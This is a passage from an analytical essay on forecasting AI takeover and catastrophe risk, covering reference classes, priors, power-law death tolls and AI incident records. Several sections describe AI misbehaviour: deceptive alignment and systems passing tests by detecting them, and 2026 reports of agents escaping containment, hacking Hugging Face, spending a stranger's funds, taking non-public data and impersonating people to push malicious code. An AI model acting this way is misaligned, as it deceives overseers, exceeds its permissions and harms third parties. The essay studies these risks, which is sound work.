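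If the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is right, exposure up to late 2025 was close to zero, but AI has improved since then, and it's hard to say when exposure begins. A forecaster who is unsure can count a fraction of a year. For example, if there is a 5% chance that this year's systems are capable of a takeover, a year without one adds roughly a twentieth of a year of exposure.

Even years in which capable systems attempt no takeover may be weaker evidence of safety than they seem. A misaligned system might behave well until it expects a takeover to succeed, a possibility known as deceptive alignment. In that case, a decade without an attempt would show only that no system had both the aim of taking over and a good enough opportunity.

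The lack of exposure means we can't infer from the absence of casualties that the risk of takeover is low, but it isn't evidence that the risk is high.

### An estimate that depends on what counts as a case

Statisticians can produce a probability for something that has never happened. They start with a distribution over the unknown chance p, called a prior, and update it after every harmless case. One standard choice when little is known is the Beta(0.5, 0.5) distribution, which is proportional to

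p^(−0.5) × (1 − p)^(−0.5)

and has an average of 50%. The chance of n harmless cases in a row is (1 − p)^n. Multiplying the two gives a Beta(0.5, n + 0.5) distribution, whose average is

0.5 / (0.5 + n + 0.5) = 0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimate therefore depends entirely on n, the number of harmless cases.

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), Zach Freitas-Groff applied this formula to inventions that might have seemed to threaten human extinction. He picked them from a timeline of historic inventions, choosing those for which he could construct a story of an extinction-like catastrophe. He counted them individually and in broad categories, and also estimated how many past technologies would have seemed threatening if the share were the same as among emerging technologies today. The table's case numbers for these three methods are worked back from his published estimates. Its first and last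 rows are added for comparison.

| What counts as a case | Harmless cases (n) | Estimated chance per case |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems capable of takeover, if none has existed | 0 | 50% |
| Threatening inventions, estimated from today's share | 7 | 6.3% |
| Categories of threatening invention | 9 | 5% |
| Threatening inventions, one by one | 81 | 0.6% |
| AI models of any kind, if there have been a million | 1,000,000 | 0.00005% |

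His range for threatening inventions, 0.61% to 6.33%, therefore comes almost entirely from whether he counts about 81 cases or about seven. The 50% in the first row is the starting assumption, unchanged because there are no cases to update it with.

The prior matters as much as the count. With a Beta(A, B) prior, the estimate after n harmless cases is A / (A + B + n), so the numerator comes entirely from the prior. A prior with a mean of 1% instead of 50%, such as Beta(0.01, 0.99), would give 0.125% after seven harmless cases, a fiftieth of the estimate in the table.

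Freitas-Groff also calculated how high the extinction risk per invention could be before the absence of any extinction became very surprising. There would still be a 1% chance that no invention caused extinction if each of 81 inventions carried a 5.5% risk, or if each of seven carried a 49% risk.

He suggests treating the main estimates as upper bounds, because they ignore other information, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years. That survival is good evidence that the risk from asteroids is low, but much weaker evidence that the risk from a new technology is low.

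### Other substitutes for a record

Inventions are only one of the substitute classes in Freitas-Groff's study. He looked for past events that resemble the arrival of superhuman AGI and used them to estimate the chance of human extinction, the share of resources otherwise available to humans that AI would control, or both. The table gives his estimates for the first fifty years.

| Substitute class | What it measures | Range | Weighted average |
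|---|---|---|---|
| **Extinction** | | | |
| Newly capable species | Share of other species that die out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Other alleged extinction threats | Chance that they end humanity | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance that one ends humanity | 0.61–6.33% | 3.9% |
| AI systems so far | Chance that they kill 8 billion people | 0–0.104% | 0.07% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | about 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
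| **Control** | | | |
| Newly capable species | Share of resources they take | about 0–50% | 6% |
| Governments and companies | Share of resources they hold | 4.7–50% | 20% |
| Major inventions | Chance that one transforms the world | 1.25–17.8% | 13.7% |
| AI systems so far | Projected share of the economy | 34.3–69.3% | 30.5% |

The last average is lower than its minimum, so the study contains at least one mistake. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough and non-academic and asks readers not to treat the numbers as final.

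He gives the most weight to **newly capable species**, because many arguments about AI already compare humans facing AI to animals facing humans. About half of all megafauna species (large animals such as mammoths) died out after people arrived. Humans are one of eight great ape species, and he knows of no extinctions caused by the other seven, so the average per great ape species is about 6%. If all of the roughly 450 primate species count as capable, the average is 0.1%. The estimate therefore ranges from 50% to 0.1%, depending on which animals a forecaster counts as capable.

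He also has to convert thousands of years of human history into fifty years of AI. He gives half the weight to the assumption that AI would act as slowly as a biological species, which makes the effect within fifty years about zero. The other half goes to the assumption that AI could do as much computation in that time as all the humans in history, which gives the full effect. Animals also die out from disease and overhunting, which may have no equivalent in a takeover, and they had no influence over how humans developed, whereas people design AI.

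Estimates also exist for other alleged extinction threats, including asteroids, exploding stars, nuclear war and pandemics. Freitas-Groff expects these estimates to be too low for AI, because an AI could pursue survivors, unlike an asteroid. There is also a selection effect, since people can only find themselves in a world where no natural disaster has yet wiped them out. The highest estimate uses a casualty record, but it extends a power law for bioterrorism to 8 billion deaths, a toll for which such records give almost no support.

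Governments and companies can stand in for superhuman AI in a forecast because they can do things that no individual can. Government spending is about 44% of the US economy, and companies own more than half of the world's assets. But organisations consist of people, so it's hard to say which resources belong to the organisation and which to its members. People may also be more willing to give resources to a government than to an AI system.

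For **consumer products**, Freitas-Groff uses recalls and safety problems. Manufacturers recall 58.5% of car models within 50 years, while the chance of dying from recalled meat is tiny. He finds this class relatively uninformative because product defects, such as faulty brakes, have little in common with misalignment. Recalls also increase when a society cares more about safety, so a high recall rate might be a good sign.

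**AI systems so far** is the least informative class for extinction, where he extrapolates from a few deaths to 8 billion. For control, he projects the share of work that machines can do, and if the trend continues for long enough, it reaches nearly 100%, which he calls unrealistic.

Across all the classes, Freitas-Groff puts the chance that AGI causes human extinction by 2070 between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 6. The average of these estimates varies more than a hundredfold depending on the method used. An ordinary weighted average gives nearly 4%, and a geometric average, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, gives about 0.03%.

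His tables also can't be read as a forecast up to 2070, because their fifty years begin when superhuman AGI arrives and would end by 2070 only if it had arrived by 2020. A forecast up to 2070 would have to include the chance that superhuman AGI arrives by then and count only the years that remain afterwards.

He concludes that existential risk estimates in the single or low double digits, in per cent, are compatible with the classes he examined. A forecaster who puts the chance of extinction well above that has to rely almost entirely on what humans did to megafauna. When someone gives a high or low estimate, this shows which comparison they must be making.

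### Why control comes out likelier than extinction

Freitas-Groff's range for AI control of current human resources is 5% to 60%, with averages of about 16% and 26%, far above those for extinction. He was surprised by this and gives three reasons:

- AI already looks likely to take over much of the work that people do.
- Humans have taken a huge share of the planet's resources, and so have the organisations they formed.
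- No invention has ended humanity, but several have transformed the world, so there are positive cases to count.

The third reason can be seen in the formula for the estimate. With a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, the estimate after k transformations in n inventions is (0.5 + k) / (n + 1). Once k is above zero, the data contribute to the numerator, so the prior matters less.

But the range for extinction is a probability, whereas much of the range for control is a share. A figure of 20% for control might mean that AI is certain to run a fifth of the economy, or that it has a one-in-five chance of running everything. The control range also includes AI that does what people want, and Freitas-Groff notes that "takeover" in his sense could even improve humanity's prospects. The range of 5% to 60% is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI. Freitas-Groff expects the risk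 of existential catastrophe, which includes permanent disempowerment as well as extinction, to lie between his two ranges.

### What conquests and extinct animals can support

Writers on AI risk often compare a takeover to a conquest. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor with fewer than 200 men, and within a few years Spain controlled most of the empire, which had millions of people. The British East India Company began as a trading firm and came to rule much of India.

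Such cases refute the claim that a small group can never take control of a much larger society, and they show how it can happen. Pizarro exploited a civil war, recruited local allies and captured one man on whom the whole government depended. The Company made itself useful to local rulers before it replaced them. People who design safeguards against AI takeover could learn from these methods.

Famous conquests by small forces don't provide a success rate, because people remember them for having succeeded. Other invasions failed, such as that of Pánfilo de Narváez, who marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, of whom four are known to have reached Mexico, and that of the Italian army Ethiopia defeated at Adwa in 1896. A list of ten successful conquests by small forces would look the same whether there had been 20 attempts, half of which succeeded, or 200, of which only 5% did.

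A historian could try to count every attempted conquest, including the failures. The count would help estimate only how likely somebody with a large advantage is to succeed once they try to seize control, not how often an AI system would try. It is doubtful that even this estimate would apply to AI, because the conquerors were human. They depended on food and local labour, they often wanted living subjects to tax, and imported diseases killed many of their opponents.

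Comparisons with animals have the same flaw, because greater intelligence led to control in one famous case and not in many others. People say that gorillas now depend on human decisions because humans are more intelligent. Freitas-Groff quotes the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's reply that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled the fate of mice.

Comparing cases within the animal record is more informative than picking one. In the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, 62–80% of megafauna died out, compared with 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where the animals had lived alongside humans for much longer. This supports the idea that a sudden arrival is more dangerous than a gradual one, although climate and geography also differed. It doesn't imply that AI arriving suddenly would have a 62–80% chance of ending humanity.

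### Whether a missing precedent should lower the estimate

Some people reasonably argue that an unprecedented disaster should get a low probability until somebody shows otherwise. Human extinction requires nearly everyone to die at about the same time, which is hard to bring about. Humanity has also survived dozens of inventions that could have looked threatening beforehand, so a forecaster who had predicted disaster each time would have a terrible record.

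However, the record of warnings is biased. If a prediction of human extinction had come true, nobody would be left to record it, so every past warning on the list must be false, however dangerous the inventions were. This argument is weaker for a takeover that leaves people alive, since the survivors would remember the warning.

A better reply is that past inventions had no aims. A steam engine doesn't resist being turned off. If the danger of AI comes from its having aims, then 81 inventions without aims are weak evidence about that danger, as are years without capable AI. The critic can answer that nobody has yet shown that AI will have dangerous aims.

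A low starting estimate therefore seems defensible. But a forecaster who uses the 0.6% from 81 inventions should be willing to raise it substantially if tests show that training regularly produces systems that seek control, because none of the 81 cases provides evidence on that question.

### Replacing counting with causal argument

Others conclude that counting past cases won't work here and that forecasters should reason about causes instead. The best-known attempt is Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which splits the risk up to 2070 into six premises and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

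1. People will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works, at an affordable cost (65%).
2. There will be strong incentives to build and use them (80%).
3. It will be much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do but still look attractive to use (40%).
4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause enormous damage (65%).
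5. This will continue until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. None of the premises mentions deaths, so the argument fits takeover better than a casualty record could. The argument also shows where evidence would help. For example, experiments on the aims systems acquire in training are relevant to the third premise, and tests of whether operators can regain control are relevant to the fifth.

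But the probabilities are still judgements. If the third and fifth premises are each 80% likely instead of 40%, the total is about 21%, and if they are each 10% likely, it is about 0.3%. Reasonable people could hold either set of estimates, and no dataset would show which is right.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more general form of this objection in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024). They accept that theory can sometimes replace a record. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact that ended a civilisation, but astronomers can calculate the rate of large impacts because they have observed thousands of small ones and know how an asteroid's energy relates to its frequency. AI risk depends on technology and politics, for which no comparable theory exists. They also reject substitute reference classes such as animal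 extinctions, which they think are no evidence of whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

Some argue that without a casualty record, forecasts of AI takeover are guesswork. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave close to zero. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, but few changed their minds.

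Track records can't show who is right either. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. Under a common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher, so someone could overestimate rare risks a thousandfold and still have an excellent record.

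Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, replied in *A case for nuanced risk assessment* that numerical estimates are useful even without a clear reference class. Nuclear weapons have been used in only one war, yet governments still have to judge how likely nuclear escalation is. A word such as "negligible" means different things to different people. Numbers also let people record in advance what would change their minds.

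Stating a risk as a number also lets people find contradictions that they couldn't find if the risk were only called negligible. Her own example shows this, probably by accident. She imagines someone who puts the chance of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day at 1%. After such an attack, this person would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. But a 1% chance of the attack times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction afterwards is already one in 100,000, ten times the person's total.

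This is a good argument for writing down probabilities, but it doesn't make them accurate. A chain like Carlsmith's can show which disagreements matter and whether someone's beliefs are consistent. A government can't determine from the chain alone whether the risk is 0.3% or 21%.

### AI as normal technology

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge. They expect the same of AI, partly because hospitals, companies and governments adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

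They also doubt that AI will become far more capable than people who use AI. As a test, they predict that it won't meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction clearly failed, their case would be weaker.

On this view, most harm will come from people who use AI for familiar purposes. Terrorism, crime and accidents would still cause the deaths, so casualty records would stay useful if adjusted for how much AI adds to people's ability to cause harm. However, the Knight First Amendment Institute essay leaves out military AI, which is a large exception because so many recorded deaths come from wars.

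Narayanan and Kapoor argue that catastrophic misalignment is unlikely because organisations test AI systems on minor tasks before trusting them with important ones, so a system that badly misreads its instructions would fail early. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible stole them, its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it. Deception makes such failures harder to catch, but they regard it as an engineering problem that developers can work on by inspecting a system's internals and using other AI to detect deception.

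The strongest reply is that this filter works only if behaviour in small tasks predicts behaviour in large ones. A careless robot fails the early tests, but a system that detects when it is being tested could pass them all. The filter would then select for systems that hide their aims well. We don't yet know whether developers can identify such a system, and we can't find out from the history of electricity, because the answer depends on the AI technology itself.

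Slow adoption may also protect people less than it seems to, because a developer runs its most capable systems itself before any hospital or ministry does. No customer had to adopt OpenAI's models before they broke out of a closed test environment and attacked another company in July 2026. The Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) treats the event as an ordinary kind of failure.

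Narayanan and Kapoor call the risk of takeover speculative, meaning that it might be zero and that research could establish whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was either going to hit or not, and further measurements settled the question.

A speculative risk can still be large enough to matter. If there is a 90% chance that AI takeover is impossible and a 10% chance that the risk is 20%, the overall risk is 2%, the same as for the asteroid YR4. But researchers don't yet agree on what observation would resolve the uncertainty about takeover, whereas astronomers knew which measurements would show whether YR4 would hit Earth.

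## Whether small AI incidents predict large AI catastrophes

Bombings that kill ten people help forecasters estimate the chance of one that kills a thousand, because the same curve fits both. If AI disasters also followed a single heavy-tailed curve, small AI incidents would give forecasters a record to help estimate the chance of a vast catastrophe, including AI takeover. Anyone who thinks AI is fairly likely to kill everyone would then also have to expect many smaller disasters.

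### Grilo's argument and Dickens's reply

Vasco Grilo and Michael Dickens, who both write about catastrophic risks, debated online whether small AI incidents predict large AI catastrophes. Dickens had given off-the-cuff estimates of a 30% chance that AI causes human extinction and perhaps a 20% chance of superintelligent AI within ten years. Grilo multiplied them to get a 6% chance of extinction within ten years.

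He then borrowed an exponent from wars. Power laws fitted to battle deaths, he wrote, have an average "tail index" of 1.60, which gives a war of any size a 0.1^1.60 = 2.51% chance of becoming ten times as large. If AI catastrophes follow the same curve, the chance of one that kills at least a tenth of humanity is

0.06 / 0.0251 = 2.39

or 239%. Grilo called this impossibly high and inferred that the 6% was too high. His own estimate of the extinction risk over ten years was below one in a million.

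Dickens liked the model but rejected the conclusion. He thought superintelligent AI would most likely kill either everyone or nobody, and that power laws suit mixtures of many different kinds of event. He estimated the chance of an AI catastrophe killing about 10% of people within ten years at roughly 1 in 1,000, far below his estimate for extinction.

He also argued against relying on a single model. Grilo had fitted a power law to predictions about small AI catastrophes on the forecasting site Metaculus, and the fitted model gave a 0.004% chance that an AI malfunction causes extinction by 2100. Someone who is 99% confident in that model, and gives the other 1% to a model with Dickens's 30%, gets a 0.3% chance of extinction, about 75 times Grilo's figure. The 1% is a judgement, but in the discussion of *Can a war cause human extinction?*, Grilo agrees that an astronomically low yearly risk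 of extinction from AI would not make sense.

### Checking the exponent

Clare and Martin's *How Bad Could a War Get?* gives 1.60 as the average across the works it reviews. Clare and Martin define the exponent by P(x) ∝ x^(−α) and write that the mean is infinite when α is below 2. That threshold is correct for a density exponent, but it is 1 for a tail exponent.

Other work agrees. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives a range of about 1.5 to 1.7 for studies of whole wars, including Clauset's density exponent of 1.53. *War Size Distribution* (González-Val, 2014) finds that the Pareto exponent, which is the tail exponent, is always less than 1.

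Braumoeller's two war figures provide another check. If a war has a 1 in 200 chance of at least twice the battle deaths of the Second World War and a 3 in 10,000 chance of 8 billion, the tail exponent is

ln(0.005 / 0.0003) / ln(8,000 million / 33 million) ≈ 0.5

Starting from all Second World War deaths instead of battle deaths would make it about 0.7. With a tail exponent of 1.60, the chance of 8 billion battle deaths would be below one in a million.

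So 1.60 is almost certainly a density exponent, and the tail exponent is 0.60. A reader's comment under Clare and Martin's article suggested calling the number a "tail index", which may be where the confusion began. The corrected calculation is

0.06 / 0.1^0.60 = 0.06 / 0.251 = 0.24

The chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity is then 24%, not 239%.

### What is left of the argument

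Someone can consistently believe in a 6% chance of extinction and a 24% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and a 3% chance that it causes extinction. That ratio of four matches the corrected curve, and the superforecasters' ratio was between five and six. The corrected curve implies an 18% chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity but not everyone, while Dickens gave about 0.1%.

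Extending the same curve to smaller disasters makes Grilo's argument stronger again. The table starts from a 6% chance of extinction and gives the expected number of AI disasters in the same ten years. The exponent of 1.0 is the one Steinhardt found for catastrophes of all kinds in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*.

| Tail exponent | At least a tenth of humanity | At least a million deaths |
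|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (wars, corrected) | 0.24 | 13 |
| 1.0 (all catastrophes) | 0.6 | 480 |
| 1.6 (as Grilo used it) | 2.4 | 105,000 |

Even with the exponent of 0.6, the curve implies about 83 AI disasters a year with at least 1,000 deaths each, far more than anyone has recorded. A 6% risk therefore looks hard to reconcile with a single war-like curve, whichever exponent is right. Grilo responds by abandoning the 6% estimate, while Dickens stops using the curve.

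The absence of these disasters doesn't show who is right, because the calculation assumes that small and large disasters come from the same systems in the same period, and the systems Dickens worries about don't exist yet.

Extrapolating from small disasters to large ones is no more reliable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that AI causes one disaster per decade that kills at least 1,000 people. The chance of extinction per decade would be about 1 in 14,000 with a tail exponent of 0.6, 1 in 8 million with 1.0, and 1 in 110 billion with 1.6. Nobody has measured the exponent for AI disasters, because there are too few to fit a curve to. Grilo's fit avoids this problem by using Metaculus forecasts of small disasters, but it only extends the forecasters' opinions to a size they may not have considered.

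As with wars, the curve might start to fall more steeply before it reaches human extinction. There would then be even more small disasters for each extinction, which would support Grilo's argument. However, he acknowledges in *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?* that the tail could instead have flatter stretches at sizes nobody has observed, which some researchers call dragon kings. Dickens's view of AI amounts to an extreme case of this.

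### Why takeover deaths might fall into two clusters

If a misaligned AI system tries to seize control and its operators stop it early, perhaps nobody dies. If it succeeds and has no use for people, it might kill nearly all of them, because nobody could then stop it. Few attempts would have a death toll between these extremes. Death tolls from bombings have no such gap, because a slightly bigger bomb kills slightly more people.

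To see what this does to a forecast, let q be the chance of a takeover that kills nearly everyone, and let S(x) be the chance that some other AI disaster kills at least x people. If the two are independent, the chance of at least x deaths, for any x up to nearly the whole population, is

P(X ≥ x) = (1 − q) × S(x) + q

The table uses invented values for S(x) and compares a world where lethal takeover is impossible with one where its chance is 5%.

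| Deaths, at least | Takeover impossible | 5% chance of lethal takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20% | 24% |
| 1 million | 1% | 6% |
| 800 million | 0.01% | 5% |
| Nearly everyone | 0% | 5% |

In the right-hand column, the probability hardly falls as the death toll rises from a million to nearly everyone. Small disasters would be equally common in both worlds because they all come from S(x). A forecaster could record thousands of them and fit the curve perfectly without learning anything about q.

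At least one older set of forecasts has a similar pattern. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too* gives loss of control a 5.7% chance of causing a catastrophe from which humanity can't recover and a 3.3% chance of causing a recoverable one. For other AI catastrophes, the unrecoverable kind is less likely (6.0% against 10.9%), as one would expect if worse disasters are rarer. These figures are some forecasters' judgements about recovery, not deaths, and they aren't evidence that the forecasters are right.

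Some AI harms might fall between small incidents and global catastrophe. An AI system could start a war and lose it after millions of deaths, or gain control of one country and get no further. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a more gradual route to catastrophe, in which many smaller disruptions weaken economies and political systems until they pass a critical threshold. On that view, small incidents matter a great deal because they are part of the catastrophe. But deaths per incident would still be the wrong measure, because a disruption that kills nobody could do lasting damage. The risk would depend on whether societies repair the damage from one disruption before the next arrives.

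### Unauthorised actions by AI agents in 2026

In 2026 several organisations disclosed that AI agents had acted on real systems without permission. In the best known case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. The OECD's AI incident monitor lists the harm as economic and reputational in *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026).

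OpenAI has since published many more cases. According to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026), a Romanian news report, its disclosure page listed 19 incidents from January to 6 October. In one, an agent used a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet to pay for something. In another, an agent changed an organisation's internal system and downloaded more than 147,000 rows of non-public data. The law firm Pinsent Masons reports that Anthropic has admitted similar incidents. At Meta, bad advice from an internal agent reportedly exposed sensitive data to unauthorised employees, though this was not a break-in.

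The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is unusual in having published its exposure, meaning the number of runs in which an incident could have occurred. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity test with seven models. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst case, an agent used invented identities to try to persuade a volunteer to accept malicious code, but the volunteer refused.

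| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 (21%) | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 (3%) | 2 |
| Five others | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These percentages don't measure how often AI fails in ordinary use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the companies' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also made the task look impossible. The 19 actions weren't independent, because most came from one agent's sustained effort and other agents later reused accounts it had left behind.

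AISI found no real-world harm, and the published accounts of the other incidents don't report any deaths. That is weak evidence of safety, because the agents had access to websites, accounts and data, but seldom to anything that could kill people. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell as saying in November 2026 that such events were so far happening "in cyberspace" but could easily happen in financial markets.

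These cases do show that AI agents sometimes take serious unauthorised actions. Pinsent Masons notes that some commentators suspected the companies of a publicity stunt. AISI's case makes that suspicion less convincing, because AISI is a government body that found the behaviour in its own tests and had to admit that its monitoring was inadequate.

The incidents are much weaker evidence about takeover. AISI concluded that the agent was trying to complete its task, but couldn't tell when the agent understood that its actions were real. Breaking rules to pass a test doesn't show that an agent wants lasting control. In a chain of premises like Carlsmith's, the incidents can raise the probability that AI systems will act outside their limits in harmful ways, but they can't be used to estimate how many people would die if a far more capable system did so.

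### Why the counts depend on reporting

The number of known incidents depends heavily on who is looking and what they choose to publish. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI published six cases in September under a new disclosure framework. Four more followed in October. According to Financiarul, those four had happened in June, but OpenAI discovered three of them only in August or September. A chart of disclosures would therefore have shown a surge in the autumn, months after the events.

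Disclosure delays make the most recent months look safer than they were. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) describes a list of 59 incidents that Manifold Security compiled, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and public disclosure. The true median is probably longer, since the list leaves out incidents that companies haven't disclosed yet.

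Another list, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It has 44 cases in which agents knowingly acted against their users' intentions. METR picked 18 of them as the most interesting from its own tests, where it had found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating. Another 21 came from Anthropic's published reports on its models, perhaps only because Anthropic publishes more. METR scores how far each agent exceeded its limits and how much it deceived people, but not how much harm it did. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

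### AI incident databases as a casualty record

General databases include a much wider range of events. The AI Incident Database, which collects media reports, added 148 entries between May and July 2026. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups them by theme. The largest group is scams and impersonation, with 27 entries, followed by political manipulation with 25. Only 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity, and some of those involve criminals who used AI as a tool.

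Atherton warns against treating the groups as measures of frequency. About 15 of the 148 entries concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, because he searched its local news for earlier cases. The entries also go back years, one of them to 2020. According to Booth (2026) in TIME, reports rose 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, but press coverage and collection methods affect both that figure and the OECD's totals.

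Some of the new entries involve deaths, and their causes have little in common:

- a mass shooting in Florida that the attacker allegedly planned with ChatGPT's help
- a US strike on an Iranian primary school, in which an AI targeting system was reportedly involved
- the suicides of people who had used chatbots or seen AI-generated videos
- a fatal crash in which a driver said that driver assistance was switched on
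- an earthquake in Turkey for which Google's alert system failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people

Adding up these deaths would produce a meaningless total. The earthquake killed more than 50,000 people in Turkey, far more than all the other events in the list combined, and AI didn't cause it. Those deaths would dominate any curve fitted to the total. For the earthquake, the relevant number is how many people a proper warning would have saved, which the database doesn't estimate.

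The shooting and the strike belong in the existing records of shootings and wars, with a note that AI may have contributed. To estimate uplift, a forecaster needs exposure data and comparable events without AI, which those records contain and a separate record of AI deaths would lack.

The OECD's monitor lists both incidents and hazards, in which AI could plausibly cause harm but hasn't yet, so a forecaster has to separate the two before counting incidents. MIT uses a language model to rate the severity of harm in the AI Incident Database's reports. The ratings make the reports easier to compare but can't correct for unreported events.

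### Incident data that would help

Forecasters could learn more from AI incidents if developers also published the exposure, as AISI did. Exposure here means the number of runs, broken down by model, what the agent could access and which safeguards were on.

Repeating the same test on each new model would show whether unauthorised actions become more common as AI improves. With about 430 independent runs of each model, researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 5% of runs to 10%. This is much more practical than looking for a trend in wars, which would take centuries of records. But researchers need to know which model each result came from, and only 12% of the disclosures that Manifold examined gave the exact model and version.

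Near misses would be especially useful if reports recorded what stopped the agent, which in AISI's worst case was one alert volunteer. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* proposes a common report format that covers the agent's assignment, the limit it broke, the evidence, how people contained the incident and its effects. With enough such reports, a forecaster could estimate how often each safeguard fails. If agents tried to insert malicious code 200 times and human reviewers missed it four times, the reviewers' failure rate would be 2%.

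Those rates would still apply only to agents about as capable as the ones in the reports. A more capable agent might deceive reviewers more often and use the same ability to defeat several safeguards, so multiplying the safeguards' failure rates as if they were independent could greatly underestimate the risk. Investigators should also record whether the agent hid its actions, sought more access than its task required, or resisted being shut down. These behaviors are closer to what a takeover would involve than the number of deaths is. The published cases have so far involved no deaths, and that could remain true until a takeover succeeded.

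## Putting both kinds of harm into one forecast

A government deciding how much to spend on disaster prevention may want one probability that covers every cause, such as the chance that a catastrophe kills at least 10% of humanity (about 800 million people) within the next 25 years. Forecasters can estimate part of that probability from records of past wars, famines and epidemics. They have to use judgement to estimate the chance of an AI takeover, and they should be able to change one estimate without changing the other.

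### A worked example

Steinhardt's base rate for events that kill at least 10% of humanity is 0.2% a year. Over 25 years that makes 0.05 expected events, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.05), or 4.9%.

Suppose that AI doubles the frequency of wars and epidemics and has no effect on famines. Wars and epidemics are nine of the 17 strict catastrophes, so the new rate is

0.2% × (8/17 + 2 × 9/17) ≈ 0.31% a year

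which gives a 7.4% chance over 25 years.

The forecaster then judges separately the chance q that misaligned AI takes over and kills at least 10% of humanity in that time. If takeover is independent of the other catastrophes,

total = 1 − (1 − 0.074) × (1 − q)

| Judged chance of such a takeover (q) | From the record | Added by the doubling | Added by takeover | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 2.5 points | 0.1 points | 7.5% |
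| 1% | 4.9% | 2.5 points | 0.9 points | 8.3% |
| 10% | 4.9% | 2.5 points | 9.3 points | 16.6% |

(The last row doesn't add up exactly because of rounding.) Only the 4.9% comes from past deaths. The doubling is invented, so even the 7.4% is partly judgement.

The calculation makes these assumptions:

- The 0.2% is correct and, without AI, would stay constant for 25 years.
- AI doubles wars and epidemics from the first day and doesn't change how deadly they are.
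- Wars, famines and epidemics have the same shares of events above 10% of humanity as of events above 1%.
- Catastrophes happen independently of each other and of a takeover.
- q already allows for the possibility that nobody builds an AI system capable of takeover in time.
- q leaves out wars and epidemics that people cause with AI's help.

The assumption of equal shares is doubtful. The full list in *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, a draft of Steinhardt's essay, has only two events that killed more than 10% of humanity, and both are epidemics: the Black Death (27%) and the Plague of Justinian (15%). If all events of this size are epidemics, doubling the rate of epidemics doubles the whole rate, and the 7.4% becomes 9.5%. If AI doubled only the rate of wars, the figure would stay at 4.9%. But two events are too few to settle the shares. Steinhardt uses a toll of 13 million for the An Lushan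 rebellion, but the highest estimate, 36 million, was nearly 13% of the people then alive and would add a war to the events above 10%.

Two events in about 2,250 years is also a rate of 0.09% a year, less than half the fitted curve's rate. Using that rate instead would lower the 4.9% figure to 2.2%.

The independence assumption affects the total much less. With q at 10%, the total would be 17.4% if a takeover and another catastrophe could never both happen, and 10% if they overlapped as much as possible. With q at 1%, it would be 8.4% in the first case and 7.4% in the second.

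Doubling probably overstates AI's effect on epidemics. Righetti estimates that AI could raise the yearly chance from 0.15% to 1% for deliberate epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. Even with a tail exponent as low as 0.6, that increase would add only about 0.001 percentage points to the yearly chance of an epidemic that kills at least 800 million, while doubling epidemics in the example adds about 0.05 points. AI could also prevent some catastrophes. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt suggests that AI-assisted research could help with famines. If AI halved the rate of famines while doubling the rates of wars and epidemics, the 7.4% forecast would fall to 6.3%.

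### Lower and higher death tolls

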